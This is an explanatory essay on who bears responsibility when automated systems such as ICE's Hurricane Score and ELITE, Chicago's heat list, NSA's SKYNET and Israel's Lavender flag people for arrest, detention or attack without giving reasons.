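# Human responsibility when AI supplies a target but not its reasons

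## What does it mean for a system to name a person without saying why?

Police forces, border agencies and armed forces use software to pick out individuals for attention, arrest or attack. The output may be a label, a score, a rank or a place on a list, and any of these is a flag if it marks a named or identifiable person for action. Examples include Chicago's police list of people at risk of violence and Lavender, an Israeli military system whose role in Gaza is in dispute. Agencies usually present such software as a decision-support system, meaning that it makes a recommendation and a person makes the formal decision. That person, the approver, decides whether a flag leads to a stop, an arrest, a detention or a strike, often without seeing the facts behind the flag.

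US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used one such flag since February 2019 on people it supervises outside detention. According to *Hurricane Score*, an entry in the 2025 AI inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), an officer or analyst reviewing a case enters what ICE already knows about the person, and a model returns a number from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a higher estimated risk that the person will abscond. With that name and score, the officer then decides whether to keep or change the person's level of supervision and monitoring technology. DHS describes the score as one of many factors and acknowledges that a wrong score could lead to stricter conditions. DHS also states that law, operational limits or government guidance rules out an individual appeal.

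The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to sort people's records by priority and recommend the next immigration action for each. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that staff accept a recommendation if they think the action is appropriate and otherwise reject it.

### How a flag is made

Such a system starts with data about many people, most of whom nobody suspects of anything. In The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of slides from June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) describe in unusual detail how they searched for al-Qaeda couriers. They began with about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan and with metadata, which records calls and locations but not the content of the calls. They reduced these records to 80 features of travel and phone use. The Intercept (2015), reporting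 on these slides and a companion presentation, lists some of the behaviour that interested the agency, such as frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets, using a phone only to receive calls, and taking overnight trips.

Next, the analysts trained a model using seven phone identities known to belong to couriers and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. They hid each of the seven in turn, trained the model on the rest, and checked whether it could find the missing one. Their best model was a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. They later added examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers whose travel looked "interesting". The first seven had presumably met a much stricter standard for being a known courier.

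The trained model scores every phone by how closely it resembles the examples. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which a person is flagged. The NSA analysts reported very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the first random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the ordinary phones, and the version with the extra examples wrongly flagged 0.008 percent. A lower threshold would have caught more couriers but also flagged more innocent people. Where to set it depends on how the person choosing weighs a missed courier against a wrongly suspected traveller, a judgment that the phone records cannot determine.

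ICE similarly trained its model on closed cases from the same supervision programme, and somebody had to set the boundary between a 3 and a 4. The Home Office says that IPIC, by contrast, "is not trained". People write its business rules by hand, and these include or exclude records according to set conditions. Managers then narrow the results to suit operational demands, which serves as a threshold.

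In the NSA's results, the highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's slide about him showed his name, photograph and terrorism watch-list number, with the label "member of Al-Qa'ida". It also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda.

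### Reasons and explanations

The reasons that matter to an approver are the facts and sources about this person that support the flag. An explanation describes how the model reached its output, and it may or may not supply good reasons.

Zaidan's flag had a partial explanation, which was that his phone moved and made calls much as couriers' phones did. But he was a reporter who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders, and that work would involve similar travel and calls. The pattern fitted his job as well as the accusation, so it was weak evidence for the accusation. The Intercept found nothing else in the presentation to support the label.

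Conversely, suppose a model too complex for anyone to understand flags a man, and the flag comes with a signed witness statement, an intercepted message and the date of each. Nobody can reconstruct how the model weighed this evidence, but the approver can still read it and judge whether it justifies an arrest.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) observes that people who ask for an explanation of a decision generally want the reasons for that outcome. The paper then defines an explanation more narrowly, as a description, intelligible to humans, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. Such a description should show how far any given input influenced the result. An explanation of this kind would be useful but incomplete for the Hurricane Score. The score's inputs include the person's number of violations, time in the programme and possession of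 a travel document, according to a letter from a DHS official that Fortune (2024) reported. An officer who learns that violations pushed a score from 3 to 5 has a good explanation of the score, but does not yet know whether the violations happened or whether one of them was caused by a flat phone battery.

Scholars disagree about how explanation relates to justification. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) says that a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which focuses on legal decisions, treats explanation as one part of justification. That view suits a court reviewing a whole decision, since the court may care about the process as well as the result. Miller's distinction is more practical for an approver reviewing a single file, who has to decide whether the facts suffice.

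According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), European data protection guidance calls for disclosing which categories of data go into a profile, why they are relevant and how the profile affects the decision, but not the exact workings of the model. Most of this information concerns the procedure, so an agency could supply all of it and still have flagged the wrong person.

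A system can also give good reasons for the wrong claim. ELITE, an app that Palantir built for ICE, fills a map with potential deportation targets and opens a dossier on each, as 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 from internal ICE material. The dossier includes an "address confidence score", which was 98.95 out of 100 in one example. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, according to the user guide as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relays it. Those are good reasons to trust the address, but they have no bearing on whether ICE may lawfully detain the person who lives there. DHS's position, in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, is that the AI supplies only address data, which officers validate before they decide on any action.

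### Why the reasons are missing

The most familiar reason a system names a person without saying why is that its model is too complex. Nobody can read the reasons for a flag from a random forest built on dozens of features. When an agency fields such a model, the approver cannot find those reasons by trying harder, so the fault lies mainly with those who chose the model and allowed people to act on its output alone. Making the model readable might not help much, because if the flag rests only on resemblance, there are no further reasons to find.

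Complexity is also a weak justification for not giving reasons in several of the known cases. The Hurricane Score comes from a quasi-binomial model, which is similar to ordinary regression and has weights a statistician can normally inspect. The Home Office says IPIC has no trained model.

The Home Office refused to tell the campaign group Privacy International explicitly which decisions IPIC makes recommendations on, arguing that migrants would submit false information to "game" the system. In *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International calls this illogical, since a list of decision types would not reveal how the tool processes anything. The group has the stronger argument, although the Home Office's worry would carry more weight if the group had asked for the rules themselves. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the campaigners Open Rights Group, still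 found IPIC opaque and found that officials routinely cited national security to avoid disclosing information about immigration AI.

Reasons withheld from the public may still be available to the official who approves the target. In Zaidan's case, the existing watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him, but the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to say what the listing was based on. Where secret sources exist, somebody with clearance has read them or could have. That person then shares responsibility for a poorly supported flag with whoever decided that the approving official could act without seeing the sources.

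Sometimes the reasons exist and are not classified, but the screen omits them. Chiusi describes a Home Office tool that marks potential "sham" marriages with a red or green light, which gives no facts about the couple. If the official sees nothing more, the reasons were left out when the tool was designed, and the agency that specified the screen could have included them at modest cost. The same may be true on American roads, where the flag is attached to a vehicle but the driver has to answer the officer's questions. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a stop in September 2025 in which an officer told a woman on a long road trip that her driving pattern had triggered a "suspicious" flag.

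The remaining and most ordinary cause is that the reasons are easily available but nobody has the time or the duty to read them. Privacy International found in Home Office documents that staff must write an explanation when they reject an IPIC recommendation but not when they accept one. Staff also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group fears that targets and backlogs will lead staff to rubber-stamp recommendations. The Home Office told the ICO that it sets no targets for acceptance or rejection, but accepting is still quicker because it requires no explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement. An approver who has access to the reasons and time to read them, but doesn't, is personally at fault. If the same approver has a hundred files to clear in a morning, much of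 the fault moves to the manager who set that workload.

### Measuring errors and misplaced trust

The base rate is the share of the screened population that belongs to the sought group. The false positive rate, labeled the false alarm rate in the NSA slides, is the share of people outside that group whom the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the group, which is usually what an approver wants to know. When the base rate is tiny, a system can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision.

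The NSA slides give no figure for the model's precision in finding couriers. They report that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, where random selection would have produced fewer than one, and the analysts took this to mean they were on the right track. The model had certainly found a real pattern, but the comparison only measures agreement with earlier suspicions, which had included Zaidan.

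Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing something because the machine did not report it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), citing the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, describes it as replacing vigilant reasoning with an automated recommendation. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. An approver who sees only a score has little way to tell which mistake they are more likely to make.

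### Causing, blame, liability and answering

Suppose an officer detains a man because a system wrongly flagged him. The officer's decision helped cause the detention, and so did the work of the people who built the model and set the threshold. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), which draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, treats this causal sense as the most general kind of responsibility. Legal liability is narrower. A person or body is liable if the law can impose a sanction on them for the outcome. The agency may be liable while the officer is not.

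*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) lists moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing as conditions that philosophers have thought necessary for blame. An unexplained flag mainly affects the knowledge condition. *Don't blame me* (2026) likewise holds that people are responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the decision situation well enough. If that is right, officers have a better excuse for a bad outcome when their agency tells them less.

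Answerability is the sense of responsibility closest to the approver's job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines a person as answerable for an act if others can sensibly ask for the reasons that justified it. The person is usually open to blame only if they lack a good justification or excuse. "The score was 5" is an adequate answer only if the officer can also explain why a 5 warranted detaining this man. The officer can't refer the question to the software either, because it has tasks but no duties under Hart's scheme as adapted in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. So an officer may have caused the harm and have a fair excuse against blame, yet still be unable to answer for the decision that bears their name. *Don't blame me* warns that overseers in unclear roles can end up as scapegoats.

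### When is the decision the approver's own?

Under official rules, the answer often depends on who acted last. A White House budget office memorandum of April 2025 requires extra safeguards where an AI output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objects that an agency can use this wording to avoid the safeguards by pointing to the human who made the final decision, however much the output influenced it. DHS uses the phrase this way when it classifies ELITE as not high-impact.

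Froude goes further and calls it a myth that people can review an AI output independently once they have seen it. But a decision can still be a person's own without that independence. A detective who acts on an informant's tip is influenced by it too, yet the decision is still the detective's if there was a real chance to check the tip. A bare flag is a problem because it gives the approver nothing to check.

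The central question is what an approver must know about a flag for the decision to be their own. Knowledge alone is not enough, because an official who has read the entire file but is not allowed to refuse is only passing on someone else's decision. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports an account on which effective overseers also need the power to intervene, self-control and the motivation to do the job properly.

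Not everyone accepts that the approver needs reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends accepting the recommendations of a demonstrably reliable system by default, while a human watches for signs that it is mistaken or outside its domain. Doctors treat laboratory results in much the same way, and few patients object. The proposal requires demonstrated reliability, and data from seven courier phones could hardly establish that for a population of 55 million. It also requires a human who can recognise an error in the case at hand, which takes some facts about the person named. People still dispute how far knowing a system's record can substitute for knowing why it picked this individual.

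## What happened when police forces ranked people by risk?

A heat list is a police ranking of people by their predicted risk of committing or suffering violence. Chicago's Strategic Subject List is the best documented, because outside researchers evaluated its first version and the city's inspector general examined its last two. Officers who used it learned little about why anyone was on it, and for most of the time it was in use, they had no independent evidence of how well it worked.

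### How Chicago chose 426 people

A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model from police records. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by researchers at the RAND Corporation, explains that the first version used only two facts about a person: how many homicide victims had been arrested with that person, and how many had been arrested with one of the person's fellow arrestees. The count went back five years and gave recent arrests more weight.

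The estimated risk rose more steeply with each extra link, so people with many links had an estimated risk of being killed thousands of times that of the general public. Saunders and colleagues attributed such figures more to the shape of the curve than to real danger, and the developers capped the score at "500+". A high score meant that someone might become a homicide victim and was not evidence that they had hurt anybody.

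Staff at the police department's operations centre then reviewed the ranking. They planned to give each of the 22 police districts its 20 highest scorers plus everyone who scored 500 or more. But some districts had few high scorers, and the staff also used their own intelligence and discretion, so the 426 people on the list of 26 March 2013 were not simply those with the highest scores.

The department called these people "persons of interest" and left district commanders to decide what to do about them. It mainly advised commanders to use existing gang-violence programmes where possible. The RAND team interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district. Seven districts reported sending officers to find listed people, usually at home. Ten said they had told officers to make contact if they noticed a listed person, and the other five combined the two approaches. Only one district had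 a formal scheme, in which the commander or a delegate visited people with a charity worker to warn them of the danger they were in.

Most senior officers paid the list little attention. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two thirds did not mention it. Senior officers gave guidance on it in fewer than one in five. That guidance included finding ways to detain listed people for the long term instead of arresting them for minor offences. This advice was ill-suited to likely victims, whom the first model did not distinguish from people likely to commit violence. However, the developers and the police told RAND that a later version showed specific risk factors with the names.

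### What the list changed

The police would not assign people to the list at random, which would have been the cleanest test. But many people with high scores had been left off, so the researchers could compare them with those who were on it. They started from 17,754 people who had at least one co-arrest link to a homicide victim. They gave each a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the police would have listed someone with that score, background and arrest history. A person with a p of 0.5 got a weight of 1, and a person with a p of 0.01 got a weight of about 0.01. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273 people. Its risk scores were still somewhat lower than those of the people on the list, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

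Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed over the next year. Three of the 426 people listed were among the city's 405 homicide victims. With so few deaths, the study could have missed a modest benefit to the people listed, but the list contained under 1 percent of the victims, so it could hardly have changed the city's total.

Citywide homicides had begun to fall before any commander saw the list. The researchers modelled monthly homicides from 2004 onwards, allowing for the seasons, and found about 3.9 fewer a month after the list was introduced. They then repeated the calculation as if the list had started in each of the previous six months, and found a larger drop for every false start date, of between 4.1 and 6.3 homicides a month.

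Police were 2.88 times more likely to arrest a listed person for a shooting than a comparable person who was not listed. This result could be a fluke, because it rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and it was the only statistically significant result among the five outcomes. Listed people also had more recorded contact with officers, but the extra contact did not account for the arrests. The police explained the arrests to RAND by saying that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

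If that is right, officers treated a prediction that someone might be shot as a reason to suspect that person of shooting someone else. Saunders and colleagues say the practice may have helped catch more perpetrators, but they measured arrests, not convictions, so their results don't show whether the police arrested the right people.

According to Morris (2016), in *Predictive Policing Did Nothing to Prevent Violence in Chicago*, the police replied that RAND had studied an early version, which had since "evolved greatly", and that the programme used no data on race or income. John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed how the police carried out the pilot more than the idea behind it. The model had changed, and its developers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a newer list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. However, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory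 Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) states that neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions 2 to 5.

### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The model now covered everyone police had arrested in the four years before the calculation, whatever the offence. It might therefore include a driver arrested for speeding but would exclude a gunshot victim with no arrests.

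Version 5 used a person's age at latest arrest, arrests for drugs, weapons and violence, recent trend in criminal incidents, gang affiliation, and history as a victim of shootings or assaults. It treated arrests the same whether they led to a conviction, an acquittal or no charge. Race was not an input, as the police said, but the inspector general noted that the racial and demographic make-up of the scored population mirrored that of arrests in Chicago. If officers did use the list to find suspects, an arrest resulting from a high score could raise that person's next score.

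Every sworn officer could look up the scores on an internal dashboard, whether or not their job required it. From March 2015 officers also wrote the scores into arrest reports. One official use was the "custom notification" programme, in which police and outreach workers visited people at risk and offered them social services. But anyone they visited could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. District commanders may also have used the score as one of ten criteria for a programme seeking tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used scores to pick people for targeted busts, and that the list included people who had never faced a charge for violence or illegal gun possession.

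Officers could act on the score without understanding it, and some badly misunderstood it. One district commander guessed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, 16.3 percent were confirmed members. Two commanders knew of no formal training, and the only training material for command staff described version 3. Nobody recalculated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a man who had kept out of trouble for two years would have looked as dangerous on the dashboard as he had at the start.

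Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* quotes a remark to The Verge by Miles Wernick, who led the model's development, comparing it to medical research on smoking. Not every smoker gets lung cancer, he said, but smoking greatly raises the risk, and "the same is true of violent crime". The comparison is fair up to a point, and it supports offering help to people with high scores. But a detective who knows that someone has a high score still needs evidence about the shooting, just as a doctor who knows that a patient smokes still needs a scan before diagnosing cancer.

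Chicago's police department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, soon after its federal grant ended. When it told the Chicago Office of Inspector General of this plan in August, it had still not received the model from the university, so for seven years it had used scores that it could not have recalculated or checked on its own.

### Other lists, from Los Angeles to Xinjiang

Under a programme called LASER, Los Angeles police ranked people with a points system that anyone could follow. A person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun and violent crime on their record, plus one point for each recent police contact that officers judged significant. Analysts put the high scorers into "chronic offender" bulletins, which gave patrol officers a photograph and a summary of each person's record, so officers had some explanation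 of why a person was listed. The weak point was the rule on police contacts, because a stop could add a point and the points encouraged further stops. In a March 2019 review, the Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission found that stations applied the criteria inconsistently, and that 44 percent of the chronic offenders it examined had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police had suspended the chronic offender database in August 2018, and they ended LASER in April 2019.

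London's Metropolitan Police started its Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012. The matrix gave each suspected gang member a score based on crime records and intelligence, and a red, amber or green label for the risk of violence. Amnesty International reported in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) that people on the matrix could face repeated police stops, and that being listed could also affect their housing, education or work because the police shared names with other public bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office investigated and issued an enforcement notice in November 2018. It found that the matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and that some boroughs kept informal lists of people who had been removed from it. A landlord or teacher who received a name could hardly have known whether it belonged to a victim or an offender. In November 2022 the force settled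 a legal challenge brought by the campaign group Liberty, accepting that it had operated the matrix unlawfully, in breach of the right to private and family life. It scrapped the matrix in 2024.

The UK Ministry of Justice has sponsored research into predicting who will kill. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, revealed the work in April 2025 from documents obtained under freedom of information law. Officials first called it the "Homicide Prediction Project" and later renamed it "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". According to Statewatch, a data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police covered victims as well as suspects, and included markers of mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry denied using data on people without a criminal conviction and said the project was only research, meant to improve its understanding of the risk that people on probation pose. If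 that is right, no officer received a name and nobody acted on a prediction, unlike with every other system described here. The project would become comparable if probation staff started to see the results. The ministry would first need to decide what staff saw beside each score and what they could do about it. The EU bans some crime prediction about individuals, but the ban does not apply in Britain.

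The gravest reported consequences come from Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's mobile app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it alerted officials to people who, for example, used an unusual amount of electricity or a phone registered to someone else. Officials then investigated and reported whether the person seemed suspicious. The app showed them what had triggered an alert, but heavy electricity use is hardly evidence of a crime, and knowing about it did not give officials a good reason to detain anyone.

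According to a bulletin in the China Cables, leaked official documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". If the bulletin is genuine, officials detained about two thirds of the people flagged that week, at a pace that left little time to investigate each case.

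### ELITE and the Woodburn arrests

ICE's deportation officers have used ELITE, Palantir's map of potential targets, since June 2025. ELITE flags people by placing them on the map and provides a dossier on each. 404 Media reported that officers can filter the map by categories including "Bios & IDs", "Location" and "Operations".

In its inventory, DHS describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that uses commercially available language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, which officers would otherwise have to read by hand. On that basis DHS exempted ELITE from the extra safeguards, as it did 45 other active uses that it had at first presumed to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Varoon Mathur, a former White House adviser on AI, told FedScoop that the categorisation was "jarring to see".

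DHS may well have described the language model accurately, but it also states in the same entry that ELITE produces "enriched leads", which officers review and share to coordinate operations. An ordinary database filter can put a person on a list of leads without a language model, and it matters little to that person which part of the software did it. DHS assessed only the address extraction, so it left out the part of ELITE most likely to influence whom officers pursue.

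The dossier may give an officer more to go on than a Chicago score did, but its value depends on where each piece of evidence came from, when it was collected and who last checked it. The addresses come partly from the US health department. In January 2026 officials at Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, improperly gave ICE data about millions of people, and ICE passed it to Palantir, according to court filings described in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had been purged. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) points to a federal law on matching records between agencies. Where the law applies, agencies must notify people and let them verify the data before acting against them. It is unclear whether the law covers ELITE, and the article reports no indication that anyone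 targeted through the app had received such a notice.

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that the ELITE app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. One recent recruit said that new officers could open it before their background checks were complete. Neither DHS nor Palantir responded to the reporter's questions. Chicago's dashboard had also been open to every officer, and the city's inspector general warned that this made misuse more likely.

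The most detailed evidence of how officers use ELITE comes from a lawsuit in Oregon. On 30 October 2025, ICE arrested more than 30 farmworkers in and around Woodburn. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the officers' testimony and the judge's findings. One officer compared ELITE to Google Maps and said it plotted people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include a lawful immigrant who had since become a US citizen. There was also testimony that the leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

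ICE's Portland office sent a team to an apartment complex that one officer called "target rich". Officers picked number plates at random and sent them to a colleague, who looked up the owners in a database. When a man got into a white van, they ran the plate and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming that the driver was the owner. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman, known in court as M-J-M-A-, and ran her face through a facial recognition app. It returned only a "similar person", and a second search returned somebody else. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

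The testimony ties ELITE more firmly to the choice of places to search than to any one arrest, so it would be wrong to blame the app for everything that happened in Woodburn. But the testimony does count against DHS's assurance that officers validate the information before they act. The officers needed to know who was driving the van, which they could not have learned from an accurate address and a correct registration record. They could have tried to find out before they followed it.

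Lawyers reached only five of the people arrested. *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (Bartholomew, 2025) reported that all five won release and that their detentions were ruled unlawful. M-J-M-A- and another Oregon resident also sued on behalf of others whom ICE had arrested without a warrant. ICE denied having any pattern or practice of such arrests, according to Dinan (2026), but Judge Mustafa Kasubhai said the arrests he had seen contradicted this. He noted that officers asked too few questions to have assessed people individually.

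In his opinion of 27 February 2026, Kasubhai wrote that officers had been "casting dragnets" over towns where they expected to find farmworkers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, his preliminary injunction allows officers in Oregon to make a civil immigration arrest without a warrant only if they first decide, on the facts about that person, that the person is likely to escape before they can get one. ICE must also document the circumstances of each such arrest and report to the court every 30 days. The injunction does not forbid the use of ELITE. The government appealed in April 2026, and the case was still active in November.

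## What is known about AI-supplied targets in war?

Courts, inspectors and freedom of information laws have made police and immigration agencies disclose much about how they flag people. Armed forces disclose far less, so outsiders rely on anonymous soldiers, leaked findings and official statements that often contradict them. Most of the evidence concerns Gaza and Minab, a town in southern Iran. In Gaza, from October 2023, the Israeli military used software that supplied tens of thousands of names for possible attack, according to officers who worked with it. In Minab, missiles destroyed a primary school on 28 February 2026. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry attributed that strike to US forces, who may have been using outdated information about the site.

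### What six officers said about Lavender

Lavender became public on 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024). The investigation reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

The officers traced the system's role to a change of policy. In earlier wars, the army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders, whom it could kill at home even with civilians nearby. Before approving a target, an officer had to check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was home. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army made every member of the military wing a human target, whatever his rank. The list grew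 from a few dozen men to tens of thousands. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it had neither their names nor enough staff to investigate them.

Lavender, which supplied the names, used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be an active fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army had trained it on data about known members, much as the NSA trained its model on known couriers, and it searched for the same features in everyone else. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, 8200, gave examples of such features when he described a similar machine in a 2021 book. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, though many people in a war change both because they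 are fleeing.

One source, who had worked with the data scientists, objected that the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on civil defence workers' calls is likely to identify other civil defence workers as militants.

The rating needed to treat someone as a target also changed. B., a senior officer, said that Lavender produced 37,000 potential targets at its peak, but that the number kept changing with the army's definition of a Hamas operative. Superiors "really shouted" at his unit for more targets, and on days when too few people had a high enough rating, the unit attacked people with lower ratings. At times the looser definition included police officers and civil defence staff. The figure of 37,000 is therefore the number of people listed under one threshold and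 definition, not the number of known fighters or of people the army attacked.

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, the army gave them general approval to adopt Lavender's lists. Intelligence staff had first checked several hundred of its names by hand and judged the system right about 90 percent of the time. After that, officers did not have to find out why the system had picked a man or look at the raw intelligence. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". He checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

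This check for a male voice could not catch what B. called the most common error, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man, because the new owner would also sound male. Lavender also sometimes flagged male relatives of militants and men who shared an operative's name and nickname, and the check could not have helped them either.

Some sources defended the arrangement. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Grief and anger can indeed distort anyone's reading of evidence, but the natural remedy would be to have a calmer colleague read the file. The procedure he described did not require anyone to read it.

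### From a name to a house

After the army identified a person by rating, it still needed a place and a time to attack. The officers told Abraham that surveillance systems could easily link each person to a family home. Tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, followed thousands of people at once. When a tracked person came home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

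Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the Israeli military was using a tool that could do this, but could not confirm further technical details. The organisation argues that phone location data cannot establish where a particular person is, especially in a war zone, where people swap and lose handsets. If a man's phone had passed to his brother, the phone's old contacts could raise the brother's rating, and its location could then trigger the alert that the target was at home. Both systems' outputs would rest on the same mistake, so the alert would not be independent evidence.

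Officers also had to consider who else was in the house. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, where previously it had allowed none. Three said they used only unguided bombs on such targets, to save expensive munitions.

Software helped with the civilian estimates too. A soldier described one such program to Elizabeth Dwoskin for her Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024). His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The program counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower, used that count to estimate how many people were in the district, and divided the estimate by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the program showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for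 a decision.

The soldier said the formula made no allowance for dead batteries or for children without phones. Suppose 1,000 people normally live in a district and 500 remain, but only 200 of them have a working phone. A direct count of phones would put occupancy at 20 percent and give a green light, although half the residents are still there. The colour did not show the person making the decision any facts they could question, and the same was true of the Home Office's red and green lights for suspected sham marriages.

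The third system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings and other structures. According to the Post, it combines the results of hundreds of predictive algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military targets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had previously found 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day.

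Some of the Gospel's flags come with reasons that a person can check. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets, and an analyst can look at the same photograph and disagree. A rating of 83 gives an analyst nothing similar to check. But the Gospel's targets also include the family homes of suspected militants, according to media reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed. The case for bombing such a home depends on the suspicion against the person who lives there, and that suspicion may have come from Lavender.

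### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military denies the central claims. In its statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack, and that the military has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the military's own further restrictions.

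In the statement, the military also says that commanders assess each target individually, weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. It says that most of the munitions used in strikes are precision-guided and that aircraft systems calculate the release point for the rest. It blames Hamas for placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools, a practice Abraham's sources confirmed to some degree. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

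The military's statement conflicts with the officers' accounts of verification, because the officers said that the army itself had dropped the requirement to check. The rest of what they said about verification described what they did in the first weeks of the war, while the statement mostly describes what the rules require. Without the claim about the dropped requirement, both accounts could be accurate if busy units ignored a sound directive.

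The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a February 2023 lecture, Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in 2021. The method he described, positive unlabelled learning, uses data about a group's known or suspected members to guess who else belongs. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology.

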